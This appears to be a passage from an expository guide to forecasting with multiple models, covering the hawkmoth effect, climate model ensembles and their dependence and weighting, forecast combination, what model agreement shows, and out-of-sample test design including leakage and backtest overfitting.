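Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, points out that stacking cannot reproduce every true distribution, because it only takes a weighted average of the models' distributions. Suppose the quantity of interest is the total of two dice, and each model describes one die. Any weighted average of the two models gives only numbers from 1 to 6, so no choice of weights will produce an 11. A forecaster with one model of growth from investment and another of growth from better methods would have the same problem if real growth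 were the sum of the two, and would need a single model that adds them.

The held-out data also have to resemble the situation in which the forecaster will use the weights. The exponential and the logistic curve with a ceiling of 10,000 agree up to t = 3, so nearly any weights score equally well there, but the forecast for t = 10 depends heavily on the weights. If one curve happened to fit the early data slightly better by chance, it could receive most of the weight.

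### Six climate equations

Cael and colleagues weighted their six versions of the climate equation by posterior probability, as Bayesian model averaging does. The leading version's 45% is therefore its probability of being the true equation if one of the six is true and all were equally plausible beforehand. But the list is open, meaning that it doesn't contain the true model, since no climate scientist thinks a one-line equation generated the temperature record.

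The leading version's advantage was still modest. If the other five shared the remaining 55% evenly, it was about four times as probable as each of them. A second record of the same length that favoured it to the same degree would raise that ratio to about 17 and its probability to 77%. The extra data would narrow the forecast around an equation that Cael and colleagues suspect fits for a temporary reason.

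Stacking would replace the 45% with a weight based on how well each version predicted held-out temperatures. It would not remove this suspicion, because every held-out temperature would come from the same historical period. A change in the pattern of warming later this century would affect the versions' accuracy only after the weights had been set. Cael and colleagues base their doubts about their best-fitting equation on larger climate models and physics. Neither weighting method uses that information unless a forecaster puts it into the prior or adds a model that represents it.

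### A nearly correct model of a fish pond

So far the wrong models have differed from reality by a noticeable amount somewhere. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that even a tiny structural error can ruin the probabilities from a nonlinear model. Their example is a pond of fish in which r is the population as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. An apprentice forecaster believes that next week's population follows the logistic map, a step-by-step relative of the logistic curve:

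apprentice's model: r_next = 4r(1 − r)

The true rule contains a small extra term. With the value Frigg and colleagues use for its size, and with q standing for r(1 − r), the two rules simplify to

apprentice's model: r_next = 4q

true rule: r_next = 3.92q + 0.32q²

The two rules' results never differ by more than 0.005 after one week. If both start from a population of exactly 0.2, they give the following values.

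| Week | Apprentice's model | True rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.635 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.925 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.790 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.896 | 0.075 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.931 | 0.529 |

The logistic map is chaotic, so a small error in the population roughly doubles each week on average. Forecasters usually deal with chaos by running the model from many slightly different starting states and reporting the spread of results. Frigg and colleagues had the apprentice and a second forecaster, who knew the true rule, use this method. Each started from the same 1,024 possible populations and counted how many ended in each of 32 equal bands.

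The forecaster with the true rule could not say exactly where the population would be, but the probabilities stayed informative. The apprentice's probabilities were close to these after two and four weeks. By the eighth week the two forecasts hardly overlapped, so the apprentice gave almost no probability to the bands where the population was likely to be. Frigg and colleagues repeated the experiment from 2,048 randomly chosen starting points. The apprentice's eight-week probabilities agreed with the correct ones in only about a quarter of cases, and in almost half they were about as misleading as in the first experiment.

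They then tested the four-week forecasts, which had looked acceptable, by having the apprentice run a casino. Nine gamblers with £1,000 each bet on which band the population would occupy in four weeks, at odds equal to one divided by the apprentice's probability. In each round, a gambler staked 10% of their money on every band whose probability fell within a fixed range, such as between one-sixteenth and one-eighth. The gamblers knew nothing about the pond that the apprentice did not know.

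After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine gamblers had at least ten times their original money, and the other two were bankrupt. When Frigg and colleagues gave the casino £1 million and repeated the game from 2,048 starting points, it usually went bankrupt within a few rounds and never lasted more than 40. Small errors in the probabilities were enough to bankrupt it, because it paid out heavily whenever an outcome occurred that the apprentice had considered very unlikely.

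### Does the fish pond represent real models?

The example alone refutes a rule many modellers rely on, that a model close enough to the truth gives forecasts close enough to what happens. The failure of this rule is called the "hawkmoth effect", by analogy with the butterfly effect of chaos. Thompson and Smith's *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect* defines it as the possibility of being arbitrarily close to the correct equations and still not close to the correct solutions.

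To extend their argument from the pond to other systems, Frigg and colleagues must assume that real models contain some structural error, which few modellers would deny, and that the systems being modelled generally lack structural stability. A system is structurally stable if a small change to its equations changes its possible paths only slightly. Almost all smooth flows in two dimensions are structurally stable, but Stephen Smale showed in 1966 that this is not true of systems in general. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction should have to argue that it is structurally stable.

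Frigg and colleagues acknowledge that the last part of this argument is plausible rather than proven. They know of no rigorous proof that probabilities from two slightly different rules must drift apart whenever structural stability is absent. In the pond example, the two sets of probabilities become similar again by weeks 16 and 32, as both approach the system's long-run pattern. They reply that nobody can count on this in general, and that a system such as the climate may have no fixed long-run pattern.

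Eric Winsberg and several co-authors have disputed the argument in a series of papers. In *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) find two very different readings of its scope and judge most of its claims overstated. The original article gives some support to both a broad and a narrow reading. Frigg and colleagues' central claim is that the slightest structural error compromises any nonlinear model's ability to give probabilities fit for decisions. Elsewhere they say that the danger depends on how detailed a prediction is, and they single out UKCP09, a set of British climate projections that offered daily weather series on a 5 km grid. On the narrow reading, the argument applies to a forecast of the hottest day in London in 2080 but largely not to a forecast of global warming. Frigg and colleagues say that it casts no doubt on human-caused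 climate change.

Winsberg and Goodwin also describe the argument as an analogy, which is only as strong as the likeness between the pond and a climate model. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg examine that likeness in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017) and object that structural instability is not the counterpart of chaos. In a chaotic system, paths from almost any two neighbouring starting states separate quickly. A system is structurally unstable if some small change to its equations alters the pattern of its paths, even if most small changes do not and the effect takes a long time to appear. For example, a frictionless pendulum is structurally unstable because any friction at all will eventually bring it to rest, yet someone who ignores a little friction can forecast the next few swings very well.

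They also object to measuring the distance between two models by their largest one-step difference, because that measure ignores slopes, among other things. A curve with many tiny, steep ripples can stay within 0.005 of a smooth one, but the ripples may completely change the result of applying the rule repeatedly. And they consider the logistic map atypical. If its coefficient is 3.83 instead of 4, most starting populations settle into a regular three-week cycle. A modest change to the equation can therefore replace chaos with order, and few people would expect a global climate model to be that sensitive.

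Nabergall and colleagues accept that in some systems model error seems to destroy a forecast's skill faster than ordinary chaos does, but they disagree about how common such systems are. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) reply that the criticisms fail, and restate their claim as a conditional: if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle what its probabilities are good for. *Climate modelling and structural stability* observes that writers sometimes use "hawkmoth effect" loosely, which has made it harder for the two sides to agree on what is in dispute.

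The critics have the stronger argument about how common this failure is, because one map and a theorem that no guarantee exists cannot show that most nonlinear models fail in this way. Any particular model may still fail. The pond example suggests that the danger is greatest when the starting data are more precise than the rule, as the apprentice's were. Errors in the starting state and errors in the rule both double about once a week, so the larger of the two dominates. If the apprentice had known the population only to within 0.05, the forecasts would have spread over most of the range within four or five weeks, while the effect of the wrong rule was still much smaller, so they would have been vague but not badly misleading.

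Forecasters can test for this danger by making a small, plausible change to a model's structure and recording when the two versions' forecasts separate. In the table above, that happens some time after week four. The check overstates how long the forecasts stay reliable if the model's real error is larger than the trial change. An exponential model would also fail the check, even though it isn't chaotic, if the trial change added a ceiling.

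### Limiting the odds

Frigg and colleagues argue that averaging over models would not have helped the apprentice. Nobody can define the set of all possible models or assign probabilities to it neutrally, and the models a forecaster does write down may all be wrong. But averaging would have helped in the pond example if the apprentice had thought of the missing term and included versions of the rule with different amounts of it.

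They tentatively propose to stop treating the model's output as probabilities. The apprentice sets a floor, such as 20%, and never offers odds longer than it implies (five to one for 20%). If the model gives an event a 95% chance, the apprentice prices it at 95% but prices its opposite at 20%. With a floor of 5%, only two of the seven successful gamblers still made money. With 10%, only one did, and with 20%, none did.

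The two prices add up to more than 100%, so they are not probabilities, and standard decision theory does not cover how to act on them. Frigg and colleagues leave that problem open. They could tell that a 20% floor was high enough because they knew the true rule and could play the game thousands of times. A real forecaster would have to set the floor from the model's past errors, and would need a record long enough to include some outcomes to which the model had given a very low probability.

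## Building an ensemble and reading its agreement

A forecaster who doubts one model's equations can run several models and compare the results. An ensemble is a set of forecasts of the same quantity, and its spread is how far those forecasts differ from one another. What the spread measures depends on what the forecaster varied.

In an initial-condition ensemble, every run uses the same equations and parameter values but a different starting state. The spread measures how far small differences in the starting state have grown by a given date. This growth matters less for long-term climate projections, which are typically averages over decades. Tebaldi and Knutti (2007) describe such averages as largely insensitive to small variations in the starting state. Averages over shorter periods or smaller regions can still vary considerably, as they did in the 49 runs for Mediterranean rainfall.

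A perturbed-parameter ensemble varies the numbers in one set of equations, while a multi-model ensemble also varies the equations. Its models come from different teams, which represent clouds or approximate ocean motion in different ways. The best-known example is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which began in 1995. Modelling centres around the world run the same experiments and put the results in a shared archive. CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6 are successive rounds of the project.

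Part of the spread of a multi-model ensemble is due to chance, though researchers often read the spread as a measure of structural uncertainty. If each model contributes one run, two models may differ because of their equations or because of random variation in the simulated weather. Repeat runs of the same model help separate the two causes. Suppose single runs from many models have a variance of 1.0, and repeat runs of any one model have a variance of 0.3. Differences between the models then account for the remaining 0.7. More repeat runs would give a more precise estimate of the 0.7 but would not reduce it.

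In *Is it possible to have confidence in climate information*, de Melo Viríssimo (2026) regards how models are formulated as the main source of uncertainty in climate projections, as Slingo and Palmer do. He lists the effect of this uncertainty on later estimates of economic damage among the open questions.

### Why averaging helps

Suppose three models forecast 8, 10 and 15, and the outcome is 12. Their squared errors are 16, 4 and 9, which average 9.67. The mean of the three forecasts is 11, and its squared error is only 1. The difference between 9.67 and 1 is exactly the spread, measured as the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own mean: (9 + 1 + 16)/3 = 8.67. This relation holds for any set of forecasts and any outcome:

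squared error of the mean = average squared error − spread

This is because each forecast's error is its difference from the mean forecast plus the mean forecast's own error. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero across the forecasts because their differences from the mean add up to zero.

The mean's squared error is therefore never larger than the members' average squared error, though it can be larger than the best member's. If the outcome had been 16, the mean would have had a squared error of 25 and the forecast of 15 a squared error of 1. Forecasters average because they seldom know in advance which member will be best. Climate models also have different strengths, so the best model for rainfall may be mediocre for wind. The mean of many climate models generally outperforms any single model when they are judged over a broad range of quantities.

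A larger spread does not by itself make the mean more accurate. Adding a fourth forecast of 30 to the three above would raise the spread from 8.67 to 74.19, but it would raise the average squared error by more, so the squared error of the mean would rise from 1 to 14.

The spread also doesn't depend on the outcome. If all three forecasts were 100 too high, they would still differ from one another by the same amounts. An ensemble's spread therefore cannot reveal an error that all its members share, and we can only tell whether the spread matches the errors by comparing the forecasts with outcomes.

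An average can also hide how an ensemble's projections are distributed. Cal-Adapt's *Model Uncertainty* (2026), a guide for climate planning in California, describes projections for the end of the century under a high emissions scenario. Most models project 3 to 5 °C of warming, but a few project 7 to 8 °C. The mean is about 4.7 °C, near the top of the main group and far below the hotter one, so a planner who saw only the mean would not know that the hotter group exists.

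### What shared errors cost

How much averaging helps in general depends on how the members' errors are related. Suppose that N members have no systematic bias, that their errors all have variance σ², and that the errors of any two members have correlation r. To find the variance of the mean's error, add up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances of rσ² each, and divide by N². The result is

variance of the mean = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/N)

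As the ensemble grows, (1 − r)/N shrinks towards zero but r stays the same. Each member's error can be split into a part common to all members and a part of its own. The correlation r is the common part's share of the variance, and averaging removes only the members' own parts. *From Many to One* (2021) uses this kind of statistical model for climate projections, where a random effect common to all the climate models makes their outputs correlated.

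Dividing σ² by the variance of the mean gives the number of independent members whose mean would have the same variance, N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

| Members | Worth, if r = 0.1 | Worth, if r = 0.3 | Worth, if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If the errors of ensemble members have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, thirty members are about as informative as three independent ones, and adding a thousand more would help very little. Forecasts of AI progress that rely on the same few measurements can also share errors.

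Dependence also makes an ensemble look more precise than it is. Shared errors move all the members together, so with r = 0.3 the variance among the members is, on average, only 70% of σ². An analyst who assumes independence divides this variance by 30, takes the square root and reports a standard error of 0.15σ. The true standard error is 0.57σ, so the reported interval is almost four times too narrow.

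### How many climate models are there?

The case for multi-model ensembles in climate research often rests on expecting the models to be independent estimates (Abramowitz et al., 2019). Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, tested this on 24 models from CMIP3. They compared each model's average climate for 1979 to 1999 with observations of 35 quantities, including temperature, rainfall and wind, and mapped where each model was too high or too low. If the models had been independent, their error maps would have been unrelated. For December-to-February rainfall, the correlation between a model's error map and the average map of all 24 ranged from 52% to 81%.

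Pennell and Reichler then calculated an effective number of models from the eigenvalues, λ, of the table of correlations between the error maps:

M_eff = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

The eigenvalues show how the variation in the maps divides among unrelated patterns. M_eff ranges from 1, when all the maps are identical and only one eigenvalue is above zero, to 24, when the maps are all unrelated and the eigenvalues are equal. For the actual maps, it was between three and four. When Pennell and Reichler removed from each map the part that matched the average map, M_eff for the northern hemisphere rose to 7.5, and a different method gave about nine. After this step, any twelve models supplied on average about 75% of the information in all 24, and a twenty-fifth model would have added only 1 to 1.5%.

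Even these figures overstate what averaging can achieve. If every pair of models has the same correlation r, the eigenvalue formula becomes N / (1 + (N − 1)r²). The formula for averaging has r in place of r², so it gives a smaller number. For 24 models, an M_eff of 3.5 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. Averaging 24 models with that correlation reduces the error of the mean only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

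Models that make similar errors in simulating today's average climate may not make similar errors in projecting future warming. Pennell and Reichler acknowledge that a model's skill at simulating the average climate may have little to do with its skill at simulating trends, but they suspect that the models' lack of diversity narrows the range of projections too.

Shared code explains some of the similarity. After removing the common error, Pennell and Reichler found nine pairs of models whose maps were still significantly correlated, and both models in each pair came from the same centre or shared code. But leaving out six of these models raised the effective number of models by less than 10%. Much of the dependence must come from practices common across the field, such as similar resolutions and similar simplifications of the same processes.

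Other researchers have traced how climate models are related. *Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) grouped models by the patterns of temperature or rainfall they produced. Models came out close together if they were from the same institution, used versions of the same atmosphere code, or were successive versions of one model. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023) studied the ancestry of the code itself. According to a summary by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), a Canadian climate service, they sorted 167 models from 38 centres into 14 families. The largest three families supplied about 70% of the models in CMIP6, up from 52% in CMIP5. *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models* (Stanley, 2023) puts the number of main families at 12.

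Related models do not always behave alike. The six CMIP6 models descended from an atmosphere model from the British Hadley Centre had very similar climate feedbacks, and their family's climate sensitivity was above average. The two largest families, with 17 and 14 models, had climate sensitivities spread widely around the average for the whole ensemble. Teams that borrow the same component still tune its parameters to suit the rest of their model. A family tree is therefore a rough guide to dependence. The formula for averaging requires the correlation between models' errors, which can be low for related models and high for unrelated ones.

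### Ensembles of opportunity

CMIP accepts results from any centre whose model meets its technical standards. Climate scientists call the result an ensemble of opportunity, because nobody selected the models to cover the plausible range of equations. *Multi-model ensembles in climate science* (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2020) criticises the sample for following no systematic plan and including few extreme possibilities. Each centre submits the model it expects to be most accurate, so the ensemble is a collection of best guesses. If ten people each give their best guess of the size of a crowd, their answers can span a much narrower range than the one any of them considers possible.

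One remedy would be to pair every atmosphere with every ocean and every treatment of clouds automatically, then have statisticians sample the combinations according to a plan. Jebeile and Crucifix argue that this would not work on its own, because sound parts often simulate the climate poorly when joined. Some early models of the atmosphere and ocean, for instance, needed an artificial flow of fresh water to keep the ocean's circulation stable. Scientists therefore have to reject some combinations after seeing the results, and a fixed rule for doing so would impose one view of what makes a model acceptable. Jebeile and Crucifix suggest choosing deliberately among existing structures that might give different answers. If climate scientists consider three numerical schemes equally valid, for example, the ensemble should include all three.

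People who use projections often have to work with a subset of the models, so they face the same problem on a smaller scale. Cal-Adapt offers eight CMIP6 models that have enough detail for California and meet its criteria for correcting bias. Two of them, EC-Earth3 and EC-Earth3-Veg, are versions of the same model, so the subset contains fewer than eight independent estimates. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium considered ancestry when it selected 16 models for Canada. These models cover ten of the 14 families, though half of the models still come from the two largest families.

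### Weights, and models that run too hot

Analysts can correct for some of these faults by weighting the models. If the errors are independent, the most accurate weighted mean gives each model a weight inversely proportional to its error variance, as *From Many to One* explains. Two models with error variances of 1 and 4 would receive weights of 80% and 20%.

Weighting by family instead addresses dependence between models. If six related models project 5 °C of warming and four unrelated models project 3 °C, the plain mean is 4.2 °C. Counting the six related models as one lowers it to 3.4 °C. According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, Kuma and colleagues found that weighting by family or ancestry lowered the average climate sensitivity of the CMIP6 models by about 0.25 °C and made almost no difference for CMIP5.

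A scheme called ClimWIP, short for Climate model Weighting by Independence and Performance, combines the two aims. The weight of model i is proportional to

exp(−(D_i/σ_D)²) / (1 + Σ_j≠i exp(−(S_ij/σ_S)²))

D_i is the distance between the model's output and observations, so the numerator falls as the model's errors grow. S_ij is the distance between the outputs of models i and j. The denominator is close to 1 for a model unlike any other and 2 for a model with one exact copy, so the two together get the weight of a single model. The analyst has to choose σ_D and σ_S. A small σ_D gives nearly all the weight to a few models, and a large σ_D makes performance almost irrelevant.

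Climate scientists can't yet check the weights against the climate of 2100, so they have treated each of a set of CMIP5 models in turn as the real climate. They weighted the CMIP6 models by how well they matched that model's simulated past, then scored the weighted ensemble against its simulated future. Weighting improved the score by about 17% on average. The test is too easy if any of the weighted models descend from the one treated as real, and it cannot detect errors that both generations of models share.

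Weights became more important with CMIP6 because some of its models warm implausibly fast. Climate sensitivities across CMIP6 ranged from about 1.8 to 5.6 °C. In its 2021 report, the IPCC combined evidence from physical processes, recent warming and ancient climates, and concluded that the true value is likely between 2.5 and 4 °C and very likely between 2 and 5 °C. Climate scientists call this the "hot model" problem, since a plain average gives the hottest models as much weight as the rest. Kuma and colleagues traced CMIP6's higher average sensitivity mainly to the six Hadley models and a similar number from the largest family. The average may therefore have counted a few shared choices about how to represent clouds several times.

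For global temperature, the IPCC stopped treating all models equally. It used several methods to adjust the CMIP6 projections to fit observed warming, then combined the results with those of a simple energy-balance model set to the IPCC's own range of climate sensitivity. Under a very high emissions scenario, the combined estimate was 4.4 °C of warming by 2081–2100, relative to 1850–1900, with a very likely range of 3.3 to 5.7 °C. The unweighted average of the CMIP6 models was higher.

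For other quantities, analysts can keep the hot models by comparing all models at the same level of global warming instead of in the same year, as Cal-Adapt does. A hot model reaches 3 °C of global warming too early, but its simulation of California in a world 3 °C warmer may still be useful. The models still differ on regional effects. At 3 °C of global warming, the warmest and coolest projections for the Sierra Nevada can be more than 2 °C apart.

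Giving hot models less weight could hide a danger if one of them is right, so the IPCC discussed unlikely but very high warming separately. Its decision to reduce their weight is defensible because it had evidence from outside the ensemble. If analysts gave a model less weight only because its results differed from the others', they would narrow the spread without learning anything about the climate. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) uses Bayesian model averaging to weight the CMIP models. Like the six climate equations, these models form an open list.

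### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In economics and business, simple averages of forecasts have often matched or beaten averages with estimated weights. Forecasters call this the forecast combination puzzle. Much of the explanation is that they have to estimate the weights from past errors, and those estimates are inaccurate.

If two unbiased forecasts have independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5, the best combination puts 60% of the weight on the better forecast and has an error variance of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, so knowing the best weights exactly would reduce the variance by only 4%. A forecaster who estimates the variances from ten past errors of each forecast will typically miss the best weight by about 15 percentage points, which raises the expected variance to about 0.66. The forecaster would need about 23 past errors from each forecast to do as well as equal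 weights.

The weights are harder to estimate when there are more forecasts, because each forecast adds another weight. Correlated errors also make them harder to estimate. If the errors of these two forecasts had a correlation of 0.9, the formula for the best weights would put 135% on the better forecast and −35% on the other. A small mistake in the estimated correlation would change these weights greatly.

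The M4 competition, which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues ran in 2018, tested 61 methods on 100,000 series of economic, business, demographic and other data. Entrants forecast the next values of each series without seeing them. One of the organisers' benchmarks was the plain average of forecasts from three exponential smoothing methods, which give recent data the most weight. This average was more accurate overall than any of the three. Twelve of the 17 most accurate methods combined forecasts, mostly statistical ones. An entry that took the median of four standard forecasts finished sixth.

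Estimated weights can succeed when there is plenty of data. The second-place entry used machine learning to weight several forecasts according to the features of each series. The winner, a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, had an error nearly 10% lower than that of the three-forecast average. Both entries could learn from 100,000 series, whereas climate forecasters have only one climate to learn from, and forecasters of a new technology may have only a few years of data.

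When data are this scarce, equal weights are a sensible starting point, but the forecaster still has to decide whether to apply them to individual models or to families of related models. Weighting each model equally gives a family of 17 models 17 times the influence of a model with no relatives. The M4 results don't settle which to choose, but a forecaster can give a group of near-copies one shared weight without estimating any error variances.

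### From agreement to truth

People also use ensembles without averaging them. When every model projects that a region will become drier, it is tempting to conclude that the region probably will. In Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, this inference comes under close examination. In its simplest form, the argument has two premises:

1. It is likely that at least one model in the ensemble is right about the hypothesis.
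2. All the models indicate that the hypothesis is true.

If all the models agree on a hypothesis and at least one of them is likely to be right, the hypothesis is likely to be true. It is easy to check whether the models agree, but hard to show that at least one of them is likely to be right.

One way to justify trusting a hypothesis on which all the models agree is to show that the ensemble covers so many plausible structures that it probably includes an adequate one. An ensemble of opportunity doesn't provide that assurance. Another way is to use a record of how often similar hypotheses proved true when all the models agreed on them. Weather forecasters have such a record, but climate scientists lack one for changes decades ahead.

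The premise that at least one model is right must also remain likely after the forecaster learns that the models agree. Suppose that, on a certain kind of question, all the models are right 20% of the time, all are wrong 5% of the time and they disagree the other 75%. At least one model is right 95% of the time. But when the models agree, they are right in only 20 cases out of 25, or 80%.

A more modest argument is that agreement should increase confidence. By Bayes' theorem, it should if the models are more likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is true than when it is false. How much confidence should rise depends on whether the models could all be wrong for the same reason. The table assumes that a hypothesis has an even chance of being true and that each model has a 70% chance of answering correctly. The last column adds a 20% chance that a common cause makes all the models give the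 same answer, which is still right 70% of the time.

| Models that all say "true" | Probability it is true, if independent | Probability it is true, with a 20% chance of a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 93% | 84% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 82% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 73% |
| 20 | Over 99.99% | 70% |

When models might agree because of something they share, agreement among twenty is less convincing than agreement among three. Twenty independent models that are each right 70% of the time would almost never be unanimous, so unanimity in an ensemble of that size suggests a common cause. The forecaster then has little more evidence than a single model would give.

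Parker also considers whether agreement makes a claim about evidence more secure, meaning less likely to fail if one assumption is false. If models with different treatments of clouds all project drying, the result does not depend on any one of those treatments, but it may still depend on an assumption that all the models share. Parker concludes that, for present-day climate models, none of these arguments justifies inferring from agreement that a projection is true, or becoming significantly more confident in it. The models' shared conclusions may still be true, and physics and observations can support them independently.

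The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd gives agreement a larger role. In *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (2015), she considers models that share a causal factor, such as warming by greenhouse gases, but differ in their other assumptions. If these models repeatedly reproduce what happened, and separate evidence supports their assumptions, their success can increase confidence in the shared cause. Because her argument requires this evidence as well as agreement, it is stronger for the causes of past warming than for detailed forecasts that nobody has tested.

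Dethier's *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling* argues that critics have wrongly blamed the models. It holds that agreement reliably indicates confirmation only when the hypotheses being compared exclude one another. For example, agreement that a region will warm may count against the claim that it will cool, but it does not help scientists choose between two explanations of the warming that could both be true.

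Disagreement among models is easier to interpret than agreement. Cal-Adapt reports that CMIP6 models all project warming in western North America, but some project more rainfall and others less. At least some of the rainfall projections must have the direction wrong. Basic physics supports the projected warming, so it would be credible even if the models were closely related.

Treating models as stores of expert judgement, as Jebeile and Crucifix do, helps to identify which kinds of dependence are harmful. Two climate models can share well-established equations of fluid motion without giving cause for distrust, just as two doctors can have studied the same anatomy. Copying another team's untested simplification is more worrying. Teams may also tune a model's climate sensitivity to lie within the range of other models, or prefer results near the middle of that range, so that agreement partly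 reflects their knowledge of one another's answers.

They therefore value scientific autonomy, meaning that each team decides how to build and tune its own model. They also suggest that each team could submit a measure of uncertainty with its best simulation, by running its model with the range of parameter values it considers reasonable. Readers could then see whether teams that agree on a best guess also agree on what to rule out.

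## Designing a test on data the model has not seen

If all the members of an ensemble share an error, only an out-of-sample test will reveal it. Of the several ways to design such a test, holding back one period of the historical data gives the weakest evidence, and publishing forecasts before anyone knows the outcome gives the strongest.

### A single held-out period

The simplest design splits the record at one date. The forecaster fits the model to the data before that date and compares its forecasts with the data after it. This gives only one test, and the held-out period may have been unusually easy or hard. A model that always forecasts no change will do much better over five quiet years than over five turbulent ones. The result can also depend on the date of the split, and a forecaster who tries several dates and reports the best result has used the test data to choose the date.

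### Rolling-origin evaluation

Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the test from many dates. The origin is the date from which a forecast starts. For monthly data and forecasts h months ahead, the procedure is:

1. Choose m, the number of months of data the model needs for its first fit.
2. Set the origin at month m.
3. Fit the model using only data available at the origin, and make every choice of variables and settings again from those data.
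4. Forecast the value h months after the origin and record the error.
5. Move the origin forward by s months and return to step 3. Stop when the forecast would run past the end of the record.
6. Summarise the errors.

Forecasters often break step 3 by choosing the settings once, on the full record, and refitting only the parameters.

With ten years of monthly data, m = 36, h = 24 and s = 1, the origins run from month 36 to month 96, which gives 61 forecasts. Neighbouring forecasts cover nearly the same period. The first covers months 37 to 60 and the second covers months 38 to 61, so they share 23 of their 24 months.

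Suppose the quantity moves by an independent random amount each month and the model always forecasts no change. Each error is the sum of 24 monthly movements. Two errors whose forecast origins are k months apart have a correlation of 1 − k/24, or zero once k reaches 24. For consecutive origins, the correlation is 0.96. The average of all 61 errors is therefore about as uncertain as the average of three independent errors. An analyst who treated the errors as independent would report a standard error between four and five times too small. The average squared error is about as uncertain as it would be with four independent forecasts.

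Weekly data would multiply the number of forecasts without adding much information, because the windows would overlap even more. The forecaster needs a longer record or has to settle for testing shorter forecasts.

### Leaving out blocks and groups

In cross-validation, the forecaster divides the data into parts and predicts each part in turn with a model fitted to the rest. Most software assigns observations to the parts at random, which works well if they are unrelated. In a time series, a randomly omitted month usually has both its neighbours in the fitting data. If a quantity moves by a random amount each month, the average of the two neighbours misses the omitted value with an error variance of half the variance of one month's change. For a forecast 24 months ahead, the error variance is 24 times the variance of one month's change. Random cross-validation would therefore make the typical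 error look about seven times smaller than it will be when the model forecasts 24 months ahead.

Leaving out whole blocks of consecutive months, with a gap on either side, removes most of this advantage. It also gives more tests than rolling-origin evaluation, since every part of the record can serve as test data. However, the model is still fitted to data from after the block, which makes the task easier than forecasting. For example, an exponential and a logistic curve that both pass through the values before and after the block will not differ much inside it.

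Observations can also be related because they come from the same country, hospital or family of climate models. Leaving out a whole group tests whether the model works for a new group, but not whether it works in a new year. Suppose a model's errors in forecasting growth for 100 countries come from a worldwide shock each year, with variance 4, and from causes specific to each country, with variance 1. If the forecaster leaves out 20 countries, each year's shock can be estimated from the other 80, and a model that allows for it will have a typical error of about 1 percentage point on the countries left out. Next year's shock can't be estimated this way because no country has data for that year yet, so the typical error is √5, or about 2.2 points. Similarly, leaving a few AI systems out of a table of benchmark scores tests how well a model fills gaps in the table, not how well it forecasts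 the scores of next year's systems.

### Forecasts published in advance

When a forecaster publishes a dated forecast, the outcome cannot have influenced it. The forecaster has to specify the quantity, the date and the data source precisely enough that others can score the forecast without help. Competitions such as M4 come close to this standard, because entrants submit their forecasts without seeing the values they are predicting.

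The main drawback of publishing forecasts in advance is that a ten-year forecast takes ten years to test, and by then the forecaster may have replaced the model. Publication also doesn't prevent selection. If many people publish forecasts and only the successful forecasters draw attention, their records look better than they should.

### How test data reach the model

Leakage occurs when information from the test period reaches the model, which can happen in steps that look harmless. For example, a forecaster may smooth a monthly series by replacing each value with the average of that month and the six months on either side. If the forecaster then splits the series into fitting and test data, the last value in the fitting data depends on the first six months of the test period.

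*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects reviews that found such errors in research based on machine learning. One review found problems in all 62 radiology papers it covered, and another found them in 53 of 100 neuropsychiatry papers. The version published in 2023 counts 294 affected papers in 17 fields.

Revised data cause a less visible kind of leakage. Suppose a statistics office first reports that the economy grew by 0.4% in a quarter, and two years later changes this to a fall of 0.2%. A hindcast that starts from the revised figure includes a downturn that forecasters did not know about at the time. To avoid this, the forecaster has to use the figures as they stood at each origin. If nobody kept the old figures, the hindcast will probably look more accurate than a real forecast would have been.

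The modeller's own knowledge of the test period is harder to exclude. Anyone who now builds a model to "forecast" 2020 from 2019 data knows that a pandemic occurred, and may include a variable that few people would have thought of in 2019.

### Choosing the best of many backtests

A forecaster can also contaminate a test by running it many times. Suppose 20 models with no skill guess whether a quantity will rise or fall in each of ten quarters. Each model has a 5.5% chance (56/1,024) of getting at least eight right. If the models guess independently, there is a 68% chance that at least one of them will do so, and with 100 models the chance is 99.6%. A forecaster who picks such a model can truthfully report at least eight correct forecasts out of ten on data the model never saw, but should expect it to get only five of the next ten right.

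In *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (2016), Bailey, Borwein and colleagues use the term backtest overfitting for trying many variations of an investment strategy on the same historical data, and describe it as a main reason strategies that look good on paper disappoint in practice. In an earlier paper, *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014), they complain that analysts rarely report how many variations they tried, so investors cannot judge how far to discount the result.

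The size of the discount follows from the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of its returns. A strategy with no skill has a true ratio of zero. Measured over y years, its annual ratio varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y. The best of N unrelated strategies will be well above zero by luck:

expected best ratio ≈ E[max_N] / √y

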